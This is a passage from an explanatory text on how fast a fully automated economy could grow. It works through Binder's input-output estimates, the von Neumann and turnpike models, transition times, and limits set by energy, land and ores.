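If owners keep reinvesting their income in machines that build machines, how fast their capital grows depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. The earlier examples assumed a figure for this, such as each machine building a third of a machine a year. In 2026 Damon Binder, a physicist by training at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to measure it. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines a growth model by the mathematician John von Neumann with government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

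### An economy with a single industry

Imagine an economy in which one industry makes one all-purpose good and machines do all the work. For every dollar of yearly output, the industry uses up 45 cents of its own product as materials and power, and another 7 cents replace worn-out equipment. The remaining 48 cents can become new equipment. The industry needs 80 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so

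growth rate = (1 − 0.45 − 0.07) / 0.80 = 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6 a year

New equipment starts producing straight away and adds to growth within the same year, so at a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year, output rises by 82% over a full year and doubles in 0.69 / 0.6 years, or about 14 months. The rates that follow are also continuous. If the industry needed twice as much capital per dollar of output, and twice as much of it wore out, growth would fall to 0.26 a year and output would double in 2.7 years.

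### Von Neumann's growth model

Industries depend on one another's output, as when steel mills use machines made of steel. Von Neumann published a model of such an economy in German in 1937, with an English translation in 1945. The model lists every available production process, each of which turns one basket of goods at the start of a period into another at the end. For example, a new lathe goes in and a year-old lathe comes out. Workers are available in any number in exchange for food and other necessities, which the model treats as one more input. That assumption suits robots and their electricity better than it suits people. All surplus goes back into production. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum growth rate that it can sustain.

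The economy can reach that rate only with a particular mix of industries. Suppose making a dollar of steel uses 20 cents of steel and requires 80 cents' worth of machines, while making a dollar of machines uses 50 cents of steel and requires 50 cents' worth of machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. In the table, the economy starts with mills that can make $100 of steel a year, and its starting capacity for building machines varies.

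| Capacity to build machines, a year | Machines in use | Machines built, a year | Growth of the machine stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $130 | $100 | 0.67 |
| $160 | $160 | $160 | 0.90 |
| $200 | $180 | $160 | 0.79 |

If the machine builders have a capacity of $100, they leave $30 of steel unused every year. If they have a capacity of $200, they run out of steel after building $160 of machines, and a fifth of their shops are idle. Both industries run at full capacity only when the machine builders' capacity is $160, and no other mix allows faster steady growth. If the economy also kept $160 of machines in hair salons and expanded the salons at the same pace, its growth rate would drop to 0.40, because hair salons supply nothing that machine builders need.

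With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

x = Mx + Rx + gCx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, and M, R and C are tables with one column for each industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, its column in M lists the materials used, its column in R lists the equipment that replaces what wears out, and its column in C lists the capital needed. Output goes to materials, replacement and growth at the rate g, and consumers get none of it. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about tables with no negative numbers, guarantees a single highest value of g and a single mix of industries that sustains it. In the example, g is 0.90 and the mix is $160 of machines to $100 of steel. The turnpike theorem in economics shows that investors who plan far enough ahead should move toward this mix whatever goods they want in the end, and switch to those goods only late in the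 plan.

### Leontief's tables

Von Neumann's model requires a production process for every good, including the raw materials that come from mines, and no single plant can carry out all of them. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji since 2001 in which robots assemble other FANUC robots day and night, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But assembly is only the last step, and people still work in the industries that supply robot makers with metal and electronics.

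The economist Wassily Leontief began collecting such recipes in the 1930s. Statisticians build his input-output tables by asking businesses what they buy and from which industries. Economists can use the tables to trace indirect demand. In the example above, a dollar of machines takes 50 cents of steel. The mills use 10 cents of steel to make that, 2 cents more to make the 10 cents, and so on, for a total of 62.5 cents.

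Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could rearm. The steel forecast is some evidence that the tables are reliable, but the mix of industries changed far less over those five years than it does in Binder's calculation.

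### Binder's maximum growth rates

Binder used the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) tables for 2017, which list the inputs that each of 398 industries uses. More recent tables weren't available because the Census Bureau surveys American businesses only every five years, and the BEA takes years to turn the answers into tables. For capital and wear, he used the BEA's records of the equipment and structures that each industry owns. These records distinguish about 60 types, such as trucks and warehouses, and he assigned each type to the industry that makes it. Because private firms also depend on public works, he added $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power utilities, which raised the capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

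He assumed that machines do all the work, that technology stays as it was in 2017, that the country neither imports nor exports, and that all output goes back into production. If the machines that replace workers cost nothing and factories keep their present hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years.

Most factories stand idle for part of the week. Running a steel mill for more hours reduces the equipment needed per ton of steel, but not the ore. In the one-industry economy, running the equipment twice as long halves the capital per dollar of output to 40 cents. Growth rises to 1.2 a year if equipment wears out in proportion to use, or to 1.29 if it ages at the same rate regardless of use. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that equipment ages with time alone, which is more accurate for pipelines than for cutting machines. If wear were proportional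 to use, the fastest rate in the table below would be about 0.09 lower.

| Plant use | Free labour | Robots and computing at Binder's central cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full output within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

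The slowest of these economies doubles in 2.1 years and the fastest in six months. Binder expects a robot workforce to fall between the last two rows, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people can, but equipment would still have to cool. The third row relies on a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce in an emergency, and such estimates are less reliable than records of actual output. The survey covers only manufacturing, so Binder combined other figures on capacity and working hours for mines, power companies and builders.

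### What robots and computing would cost

The last two columns depend on the price of artificial labour. Binder's simplest argument that it would be cheap compares the price of a robot with the value of its work. A robot that does the work of one person at $30 an hour, for all 8,760 hours of the year, does $262,800 worth of work a year. If the robot costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks.

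The $30 an hour is a cautious figure because it leaves out benefits, management and other costs of employing a person, but the calculation's other inputs are optimistic. Full-size humanoids cost hundreds of thousands of dollars when Binder wrote. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, so $30,000 is a forecast of the price under mass production. The calculation also assumes that the robot never stops for charging or repairs, works as fast as a person and has useful work to do around the clock. A $100,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would take 16 months to pay for itself. If plentiful robots then pushed the price of an hour's work down to $10, it would take four years.

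The growth rates are less sensitive than the payback calculation, because robots are a small part of the capital that has to multiply. Binder gives each industry robots and computing in proportion to the wages it pays. He assumes that one $30,000 robot replaces about four manual workers, each earning $70,000 a year, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Every worker's replacement also needs computing. In a 2020 study, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith thought that a quadrillion calculations a second would plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips does about 30 quadrillion and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Running around the clock, it could replace about 130 people, since each works only about 2,000 hours a year. That is about 5 cents' worth of servers per dollar of yearly wages.

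With these costs, growth falls only from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. At ten times the cost, growth falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder's own table shows this drop of two fifths, although he wrote in his August 2026 essay that a tenfold increase would not change the growth rate significantly.

Computing is the more uncertain of the two costs. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth to a hundred times his central figure. At the top of that range, an industry would spend about $1.50 on computing for every dollar of wages it saved, so firms would do better to keep their workers. Binder (as djbinder) agreed in a reply to readers that much higher computing costs could slow growth substantially. He did not expect the slowdown to last long, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling.

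### Where the speed comes from

The economy that grows at the maximum rate looks very different from today's. The table gives the largest changes at Binder's central costs.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Steel and other primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
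| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | none listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | none listed | 0.5% |

Construction, machinery and the two metal industries would make up half of all output, up from about 7% today. These shares use current prices, which would change a great deal, so the direction of each change in share is more reliable than its size.

This mix explains much of the difference between Binder's result and an aggregate calculation. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and 5% depreciation, an economy that saves a quarter of its output grows by about 3% a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses the one-industry economy, where 80 cents of capital produce 55 cents of output after subtracting materials, a capital-output ratio of 1.45.

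| Economy | Calculation | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a quarter of its output, ratio of 3 | 0.25 / 3 − 0.05 | 3% |
| Reinvests everything, ratio of 3 | 1 / 3 − 0.05 | 28% |
| Reinvests everything, ratio of 1.45 | 1 / 1.45 − 0.09 | 60% |

The first jump comes from full reinvestment, which no real economy practises. How much people would save is a separate question. The second jump comes from leaving out capital that does not help to make more capital. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts American fixed assets at about $50 trillion, most of it in sectors such as housing, shops and health care that are larger than a fast-growing economy would need. A house requires a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly rent and does not help to produce anything else. Depreciation is higher in the last row because machines wear out faster than houses.

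Cheap artificial labour matters too, since the workers who now help produce that output must be replaced. On Binder's figures, replacing one manual worker takes about $11,000 of robots and servers. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, robot workers cost between $117,000 and $600,000, and an A of 0.33 required the lower price. At $11,000, the same formula gives an A of about 1.6, which would allow much faster growth than Binder's. This is because firms in that example can replace other equipment with robots as robots get cheaper, while Binder's first calculation keeps the mix of inputs for each product fixed.

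Machine tools could multiply far faster than the whole economy. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates how long each industry would take to replace its own kind of capital if plants ran round the clock and had no offices for human staff. American machine tool makers would need about 29 days of output to replace all the machine tools that this output depends on, including those in their suppliers' plants. Steelmakers would need 18 days. Hanson's claim that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months therefore fits one kind of equipment at a time. But new machine tools need buildings, power and steel, and when everything has to grow together, the same calculation gives a growth rate of at most 1.15 a year, or a doubling in seven months.

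### Testing the tables

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that divide each economy into 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data looked faulty. Estimates for the rest range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54, which gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. These results make it unlikely that the American estimate is due to unusual data. However, a mistake in the method could affect all the estimates, because the method is nearly the same for every country. The comparison also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

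The age of the tables probably matters little. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with equipment. If that decline continued at the same pace after 2017, the rate for 2026 would be about a tenth lower than Binder's.

The tables record dollars rather than physical quantities such as tons of steel, but a price difference that applies to all buyers doesn't change the maximum growth rate. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, making a dollar's worth of machines would take $1 of steel instead of 50 cents, but making a dollar's worth of steel would take only 40 cents' worth of machines, and the maximum growth rate would still be 0.90. The method works less well when an industry sells different things to different customers, because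 it treats a dollar of semiconductors as the same product whether the buyer gets light-emitting diodes or part of an AI chip.

The capital data is the weakest part of the calculation. The tables describe purchases for 398 industries, but the records of capital per dollar of output cover only about 70 groups, so each industry gets its group's average. Machine tool makers, for example, get the same figure as farm machinery makers. When Binder reduced the calculation to 71 industries, the rate at today's plant use fell only from 0.61 to 0.57. This suggests that fine detail about purchases makes little difference, but it does not test the capital figures, because they were already that coarse.

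Fixed assets also don't include stocks of materials and half-finished goods, which have to grow along with everything else. The third part of the series adds the time that goods spend in production and transport. Accounting for this time and for construction delays lowers the rate for plants running round the clock from 0.79 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

### Can chip production double every year?

One reader of the first part thought advanced semiconductors would probably be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital each year with current technology. Binder, replying as djbinder, said chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back an economy that has already adapted to fast growth. If chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them.

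A rough calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose a new chip plant takes three years to start producing, in an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.56 a year. Output rises 5.4-fold in that time, so the economy must always be building plants for 5.4 times as many chips as it currently uses. This multiplies the cost of the plants, but data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's mix, so the economy could still afford them.

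The reader answered that everything depends on whether enormous spending can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after several doublings even if they were not at first. Input-output tables cannot settle this because they show what chipmakers bought on average in 2017, when nobody was trying to double the industry every year. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Binder's model assumes that the United States would have to make all such equipment itself. Another reader pointed out that production of older types of chip would be much easier to scale up. That would help most with the simple controllers in machines. It would help less with running large AI models, which would need more of the older chips and more electricity to do the same work.

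The model's averages may also obscure how much equipment chip plants need. These plants hold far more equipment per dollar of sales than most electronics companies do, but the model gives them the average for all makers of computers and electronics. Binder conceded that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. His later work addresses part of the problem. The third part gives chip plants their own start-up delay and allows 90 days to process a silicon wafer, although it then shortens these times for an economy run by AI. In the fourth part, he writes that chips, robots and vehicles need long supply chains, could be more constraining than energy, and are harder to reason about from first principles.

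### Recipes for an economy without workers

Binder had published three more parts by June 2026. One of them argues that the first estimate is too low because it assumes factories designed for people. An automated mine needs no canteen or payroll office, and its trucks need no cabs. Building machines to last 30 years would also make little sense in an economy that doubles every year, since output would grow a billionfold in that time. Lighter equipment that wears out sooner would be cheaper. Firms could also use more robots and less of everything else, and bring average plants closer to the best ones.

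Binder estimates that these changes would raise the maximum rate to about 1.3 or 1.4 a year. He then looks for older methods that used less equipment. A 1947 steel mill might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it tied up less capital per ton of steel, which makes it the better choice when robots are cheap. His program could choose among recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades. Using the cheapest recipe for each product, together with leaner buildings, lighter machines and better management, gives 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

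These higher rates deserve less confidence than the 0.56. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could lighten each type of equipment, and Binder says the estimates are not based on measurements. Nobody has run a 1947 steel mill with robots either. The direction of the adjustment seems right, since firms would stop buying office buildings for workers they no longer employ, but its size is little more than a guess.

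An engineer who commented on that part had separately estimated how long a machine shop with human workers would take to copy its own equipment, and also got about a year. Running the shop round the clock shortened this, but the largest gain came from making everything smaller, because most industrial processes run about five times faster at a fifth of the size. He arrived at a doubling time of about five weeks. However, a fifth-scale part weighs only 1/125 as much as the full-size version, so the shop could double this quickly only by making miniature equipment. It would have to build full-size equipment at some point, and he did not work out how much of its capacity to reserve for that.

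Binder published the series on the web forum LessWrong, without peer review, and wrote the appendices, which contain the mathematics and data sources, with heavy help from AI. In May 2026 he recalibrated the robot and computing figures, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Forethought's rough estimate for the first doubling of robots is also about a year, which gives Binder's figure some support. However, Tom Davidson, who helped write Forethought's estimate, also commented on Binder's drafts, and both calculations assume that machines can already do every job. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

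## How long the switch from today's economy would take

Once machines could do all the work, the American economy still could not grow at its maximum rate right away, because it has the wrong equipment. Machinery makers, for example, would have to go from about 1% of output to about 17%. Even if they doubled in size every six months while no other industry grew, they would need about two years to get there. Binder adds that the machine tools for building robots are in short supply. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates how long the switch would take, first with a single equation and then industry by industry.

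### A small automated sector inside the old economy

Suppose investors put a share f of GDP each year into factories that robots run, and these factories reinvest everything they make. The old economy stays the same size. The automated sector's capital, K, then grows from its own output and from outside money:

yearly change in K = gK + fY

Here Y is the old economy's GDP and g is the maximum growth rate. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. With a capital-output ratio of 3, the sector needs capital worth 3Y by then, which takes

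years to double = ln(1 + 3g/f) / g

American businesses invest about 18% of GDP, and about 13% of GDP goes into buildings and equipment, including housing. Binder treats 13% as the most that investors could divert, and finds that the economy would double in about five years if they diverted all of it, and in about twelve if they diverted only 0.1% of GDP. The table shows the formula's results at three growth rates, and those in the middle column are close to his.

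| Share of GDP diverted | g = 0.3 a year | g = 0.6 a year | g = 1.2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

The smallest seed is 130 times smaller than the largest, but a sector that doubles every 14 months makes up that difference in about seven doublings, or eight years. After one doubling time, the sector reinvests more from its own output than it receives from outside, however small the seed was. Halving the seed therefore delays the sector's growth by about one doubling time without otherwise changing it.

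If investors diverted all 13%, as the equation assumes, the old economy would shrink because nobody would replace its worn-out buildings and machines. If they could spare only 3%, doubling would take 6.9 years at a growth rate of 0.6. A more serious problem is that the equation assumes investors can buy whatever equipment they want, but they could not buy sixteen times as many machine tools as the industry can make.

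### Seventy-one industries and one planner

Binder's second model covers 71 industries, using a coarser version of the tables he used for the maximum growth rate. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity to build in it. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows, although the planner can leave equipment idle. Materials, replacements and new equipment have to come out of current production. Households keep receiving what they consume today, imports and exports stay the same, and everything else goes into growth.

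The planner also needs a goal, but by the turnpike theorem the choice of goal hardly affects a long plan. Suppose machine builders can make as much equipment each year as they own, either for themselves or for shoe factories. They start with one unit, and the planner wants as much shoe-factory equipment as possible after ten years. If the builders split their output evenly every year, they make about 57 units of it. If they build only for themselves for nine years and only for shoe factories in the tenth, they make 512. A planner who wanted hospitals would spend the first nine years the same way.

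Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the turnpike theorem in 1958 by analogy with a long drive, on which it is faster to go out of the way to reach the motorway and leave it only near the destination. On a short trip the detour may not save time. Similarly, a government that expected a war within two years might build weapons factories straight away.

In this model, different sectors of the economy double at different times. Machinery and metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities (electricity, gas and water) come last. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

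| | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling | Third doubling | Doubling time at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as today | 4.1 years | 1.7 more | 1.4 more | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing at Binder's central cost, plants used as today | 4.3 years | 1.9 more | 1.5 more | 1.3 years |
| The same costs, plants running round the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 more | 1.1 more | 1.0 year |

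The first doubling is slow because the economy is still changing its mix of industries. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix. The cost of robots again makes little difference.

In the round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder compares this with a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on robot-parts suppliers, that makers could plausibly produce 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand were very strong. The two are roughly consistent, but the comparison tests only the robot numbers, and in his model energy and raw materials constrain the economy much more. That is also why his four years do not contradict Forethought's estimate that robots would first double in about a year.

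### Why energy is slowest

Utilities are already a large part of the economy, so the planner has little slack elsewhere to redirect towards them. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, today's electricity supply also needs about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, more than nine times the 80 cents in the earlier one-industry economy. Machinery making is a small industry, so a small share of the country's steel and construction is enough to double it.

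Running plants round the clock saves almost two years, mainly because much equipment stands idle at night. According to Binder's figures, the working week is 40 hours in construction, 46 in mining and 140 in utilities. Existing cranes and excavators could therefore do several times as much work if suppliers could provide enough materials.

Utilities run at about 73% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would raise output by more than a third without new power stations. But grid operators keep part of that margin for hot afternoons and breakdowns. Factories that worked all night would spread demand more evenly, but the grid would still need some spare power plants, so the 2.4-year estimate is probably optimistic.

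### Factories that are still being built

These times assume that new equipment starts producing immediately, but a half-built factory ties up steel, machines and labour without producing anything. The faster the economy grows, the more output it loses this way.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the effect in an economy with one industry. If each machine builds A machines a year and nothing wears out, growth without delay is A. With a delay of T years, the machines that start work today came from the smaller economy of T years ago, so

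g = A × e^(−gT)

If A is 0.6, a construction delay of one year lowers growth from 0.60 to 0.40 a year, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.32. Doubling A to 1.2 with a one-year delay raises growth only from 0.40 to 0.64. Once delays are long compared with the doubling time, faster construction raises growth more than better machines do.

The next table gives the effect on the maximum growth rate in the full 398-industry calculation, with plants running round the clock.

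| Average wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Three months | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Six months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The average wait between putting in materials and opening the factory is about half the construction time, because builders add materials until just before it opens. Most factories now take one to two years to build, so the table's six-month and one-year columns apply, with growth between 0.54 and 0.68. Binder thinks robot crews could cut construction to three to six months. Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy would double every year and a half.

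Delays in getting new capital lengthen the first doubling more than the second. With plants running round the clock, utilities first double after 2.4 years if there are no delays, 4.1 years if the average wait for all new capital is half a year, and 5.6 years if it is one year. The second doubling takes another 1.4, 1.9 and 2.2 years, respectively.

A half-year wait at each stage adds 1.7 years to the switch because the waits add up along the supply chain. Machine tools equip a turbine factory, the factory's turbines go into a power station, and the power station has to open before the next factories can use its electricity. Binder also assumes that no construction is under way at the start, which overstates the delay somewhat because some new plants would already be close to opening.

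In an August 2026 essay, Binder says electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. Both figures match plants that run around the clock with half-year waits. The four-year figure also matches plants that keep today's hours and have no waits. Plants that keep today's hours and do have waits would take longer than in either case.

### Reusing what already exists

Binder also tested whether the planner could speed up the switch by dismantling some of the country's $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment. In this version, the planner can close a car factory, for example, and use its building and machines elsewhere. The planner recovers only part of their value because the building may suit its new use badly and the machines may only be good for parts.

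Repurposing existing capital brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even when the planner can recover an unrealistically high share of it. Most existing capital makes things that people still want, so the planner cannot take it without cutting consumption. Much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Letting households put off buying durable goods such as cars and fridges also makes almost no difference, because those purchases are less than 2% of consumption.

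### Markets instead of a planner

All these results describe the fastest schedule the planner could achieve. A real economy has no one coordinating 71 industries with full knowledge of the next ten years. Machine tool makers would have to expand several times over before most of their future customers had built their factories, and a firm that misjudged the timing could go bankrupt.

Binder expects prices to lead investors and workers to do much of what the planner would have them do. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Owners of idle factories would restart them, and more people might work in factories during the boom. A market could plausibly move toward the planner's outcome this way, but this conflicts with the assumption that households keep consuming as before. A family that wanted to extend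 its house would bid against robot factories for builders and steel, so either families would buy less or the switch would take longer. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption at today's level for several years, and an economy that saved less would also take longer to double.

The model also assumes that full automation arrives everywhere at once, in an economy that has not prepared for it. Binder points out that this could make his estimates wrong in either direction. Investors might take time to react, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But firms would probably have started building robots and factories before machines could do every job. In the one-equation model, if the automated sector already owned a tenth of the country's capital at the start, investing 13% of GDP would double the economy in about three years instead of 4.5.

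In Forethought's account the switch is more gradual, with AI systems directing human workers before robots replace them. If those workers spent that time building machine tools and power stations, much of the first doubling would be over before full automation began. If they mostly made consumer goods, the doubling would have barely started by then.

### Trade

In Binder's model, the United States keeps its present trade but has to make all additional equipment itself. A single country could move faster by importing machine tools, chip-making machines and transformers. If many countries tried this at once, they would compete for the same suppliers, and the world as a whole cannot import anything. The time the world would need depends largely on how close its present mix of industries is to the mix that would grow fastest.

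The switch could be considerably faster in China than in the American figures. In a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he could not find reliable Chinese data but would expect a somewhat higher maximum growth rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour. China's first doubling would also be faster if it starts with larger machinery and metals industries relative to its economy.

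### Permits, queues and adoption

The delays in these models are construction times. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which Binder later gave each industry its own delay, assumes that AI would eliminate all regulatory and administrative time. It also leaves out order backlogs. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers can wait years because the factories are full. Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy that has already built enough transformer factories, but the switch would begin with today's queue. The model's 71 industries are too broad to show that queue, because transformer makers are grouped with makers of household appliances.

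Permits affect the first doubling more than later growth. A two-year wait for approval ties up very little capital if the firm has not yet bought materials. Firms in a fast-growing economy could apply early, although at a growth rate of 0.6 a year they would need approvals for more than three times as many plants as the economy's current size required. No one can apply early for the first wave, so a two-year wait could delay the start by up to two years. The summary of Moorhouse's interview says that Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. Early applications make this easier to believe for the steady rate, but the first doubling would still come later. Inspections that stop work on a half-built factory slow growth more than permit waits do, because they have the same effect as slower construction.

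Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst delay the explosion. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he considers a few years of adoption unimportant compared with that uncertainty. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* similarly says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared so far.

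Binder's comparison is fair for judging when an industrial explosion would happen. But a few years is about as long as his first doubling takes, so slow adoption could double the time between the arrival of the technology and a visibly larger economy. The evidence on generative AI comes from software that runs on computers people already own, whereas adopting robots means buying them, redesigning factories around them and insuring the result.

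Binder agrees that regulation would slow the build-out, but he thinks governments would find it very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another, and if the United States held back while China did not, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to build would never go away. This argument gives more reason to doubt that a lasting ban in one country would stop the build-out than to doubt that slow approvals in every country would delay it. It also assumes that a permissive country could get the equipment. A small country would have to import nearly all of its first machine tools, chips and power equipment, and the few countries that make the most advanced versions could refuse to sell them.

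## Whether minerals, energy and land would slow it

Factories can build machine tools, robots and power stations, but not land, ore deposits or sunlight. If nothing can replace these inputs, machines would multiply until each had too little land, metal or energy to work with, just as machines run short of workers in Solow's model. Trammell and Korinek call this a common objection to rapid growth through automation.

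### Growth with a fixed amount of land

Trammell and Korinek add one fixed input to their model of a fully automated economy. They call it land, but it stands for every natural resource. Once machines do nearly all the work, output is roughly

Y = A × K^0.95 × W^0.05

Here W is land, A is general technology, and the exponent 0.05 is land's share of income. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, and their share is not rising appreciably.

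If technology is frozen, this is Solow's model with land in place of workers, so growth eventually stops. That takes a very long time, because each added machine produces almost as much as the one before. When capital grows a thousandfold, output per unit of capital falls to 1000^(−0.05), or about 71%, of its starting level. Suppose, as before, that a machine initially builds 0.33 machines a year, the economy saves half its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. Capital then grows 11.5% a year at first and still grows 6.7% a year after the thousandfold rise. Growth reaches zero only when capital is about 23 billion times its starting level.

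If technology improves, growth never stops. Capital grows as fast as output in the long run, so g_Y = g_A + 0.95 g_Y, which gives

g_Y = g_A / 0.05

where g_Y is the growth of output and g_A is the growth of technology. Technology that improves by 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in Solow's economy with a capital share of one third. The economy approaches that rate slowly, though. In the example above, growth would have risen from 11.5% to only about 15% after fifty years.

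Without land, the same steady improvement would make growth speed up forever. With land, growth could still speed up if machines also did the research. By Trammell and Korinek's condition, if research has to double three times for technology to double, growth accelerates as long as land's share is below one third.

When machines are perfect substitutes for workers and land is unlimited, wages stay constant. If the amount of land is fixed, a growing number of machines competes with workers for it, and wages and output per unit of capital both fall by 29% after the thousandfold rise.

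This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is exactly one. If it is lower, land is a complement to the other inputs and the limit arrives much sooner. The table compares the two cases, with the same saving and depreciation rates and no technological progress.

| Capital (start = 1) | Growth a year, elasticity 1 | Growth a year, elasticity 0.5 | Land's share of income, elasticity 0.5 |
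|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 6.4% | 34% |
| 47 | 8.6% | 0% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | out of reach | |

At an elasticity of 0.5, growth stops when output reaches 14 times its starting level, and landowners then receive most of the income. Land's share of income starts at 5% in both economies, so today's low share does not show which is more realistic.

Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, and the rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in the crust at low concentrations. There is also a precedent for escaping such a limit. *Explosive growth from substitution* reports that Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) attribute much of Britain's faster growth in the Industrial Revolution to its falling dependence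 on land. But that change relied on new technology, so it is weak evidence about an economy whose technology is frozen.

### Poorer ores

Binder estimates the effect of depletion industry by industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each ton. He multiplies the equipment that mines require and recalculates the maximum growth rate, which is 0.79 a year with plants running round the clock.

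| Industry that needs more equipment | Growth if it needs 2 times as much | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All of them | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Metals matter little in this calculation because the economy spends little on mining them. To judge which column is realistic, Binder assumes that mining and milling costs are inversely proportional to the ore's grade, the percentage of metal in it. If the grade halves, a mine must dig and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Smelting costs do not change, because mills concentrate all ore to the same standard first.

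Copper is the bulk metal most at risk of becoming scarce. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. People have mined some 800 million tonnes, nearly all of it still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining roughly as much again. Binder estimates that this would push the poorest ore in use down to 0.37% copper and raise mining costs to 1.4 times today's level. In an economy five times as large as today's, the poorest ore would be 0.25% copper and mining costs would double. In one ten times as large, the poorest ore would be about 0.15% copper and costs would be 3.3 times today's. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy.

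For the first few doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to cost two to three times as much and iron about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year. But by his rule, an economy ten times as large would contain 8,000 million tonnes of copper, while geologists estimate total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5,000 to 6,000 million. An economy that large would have to use less copper per machine.

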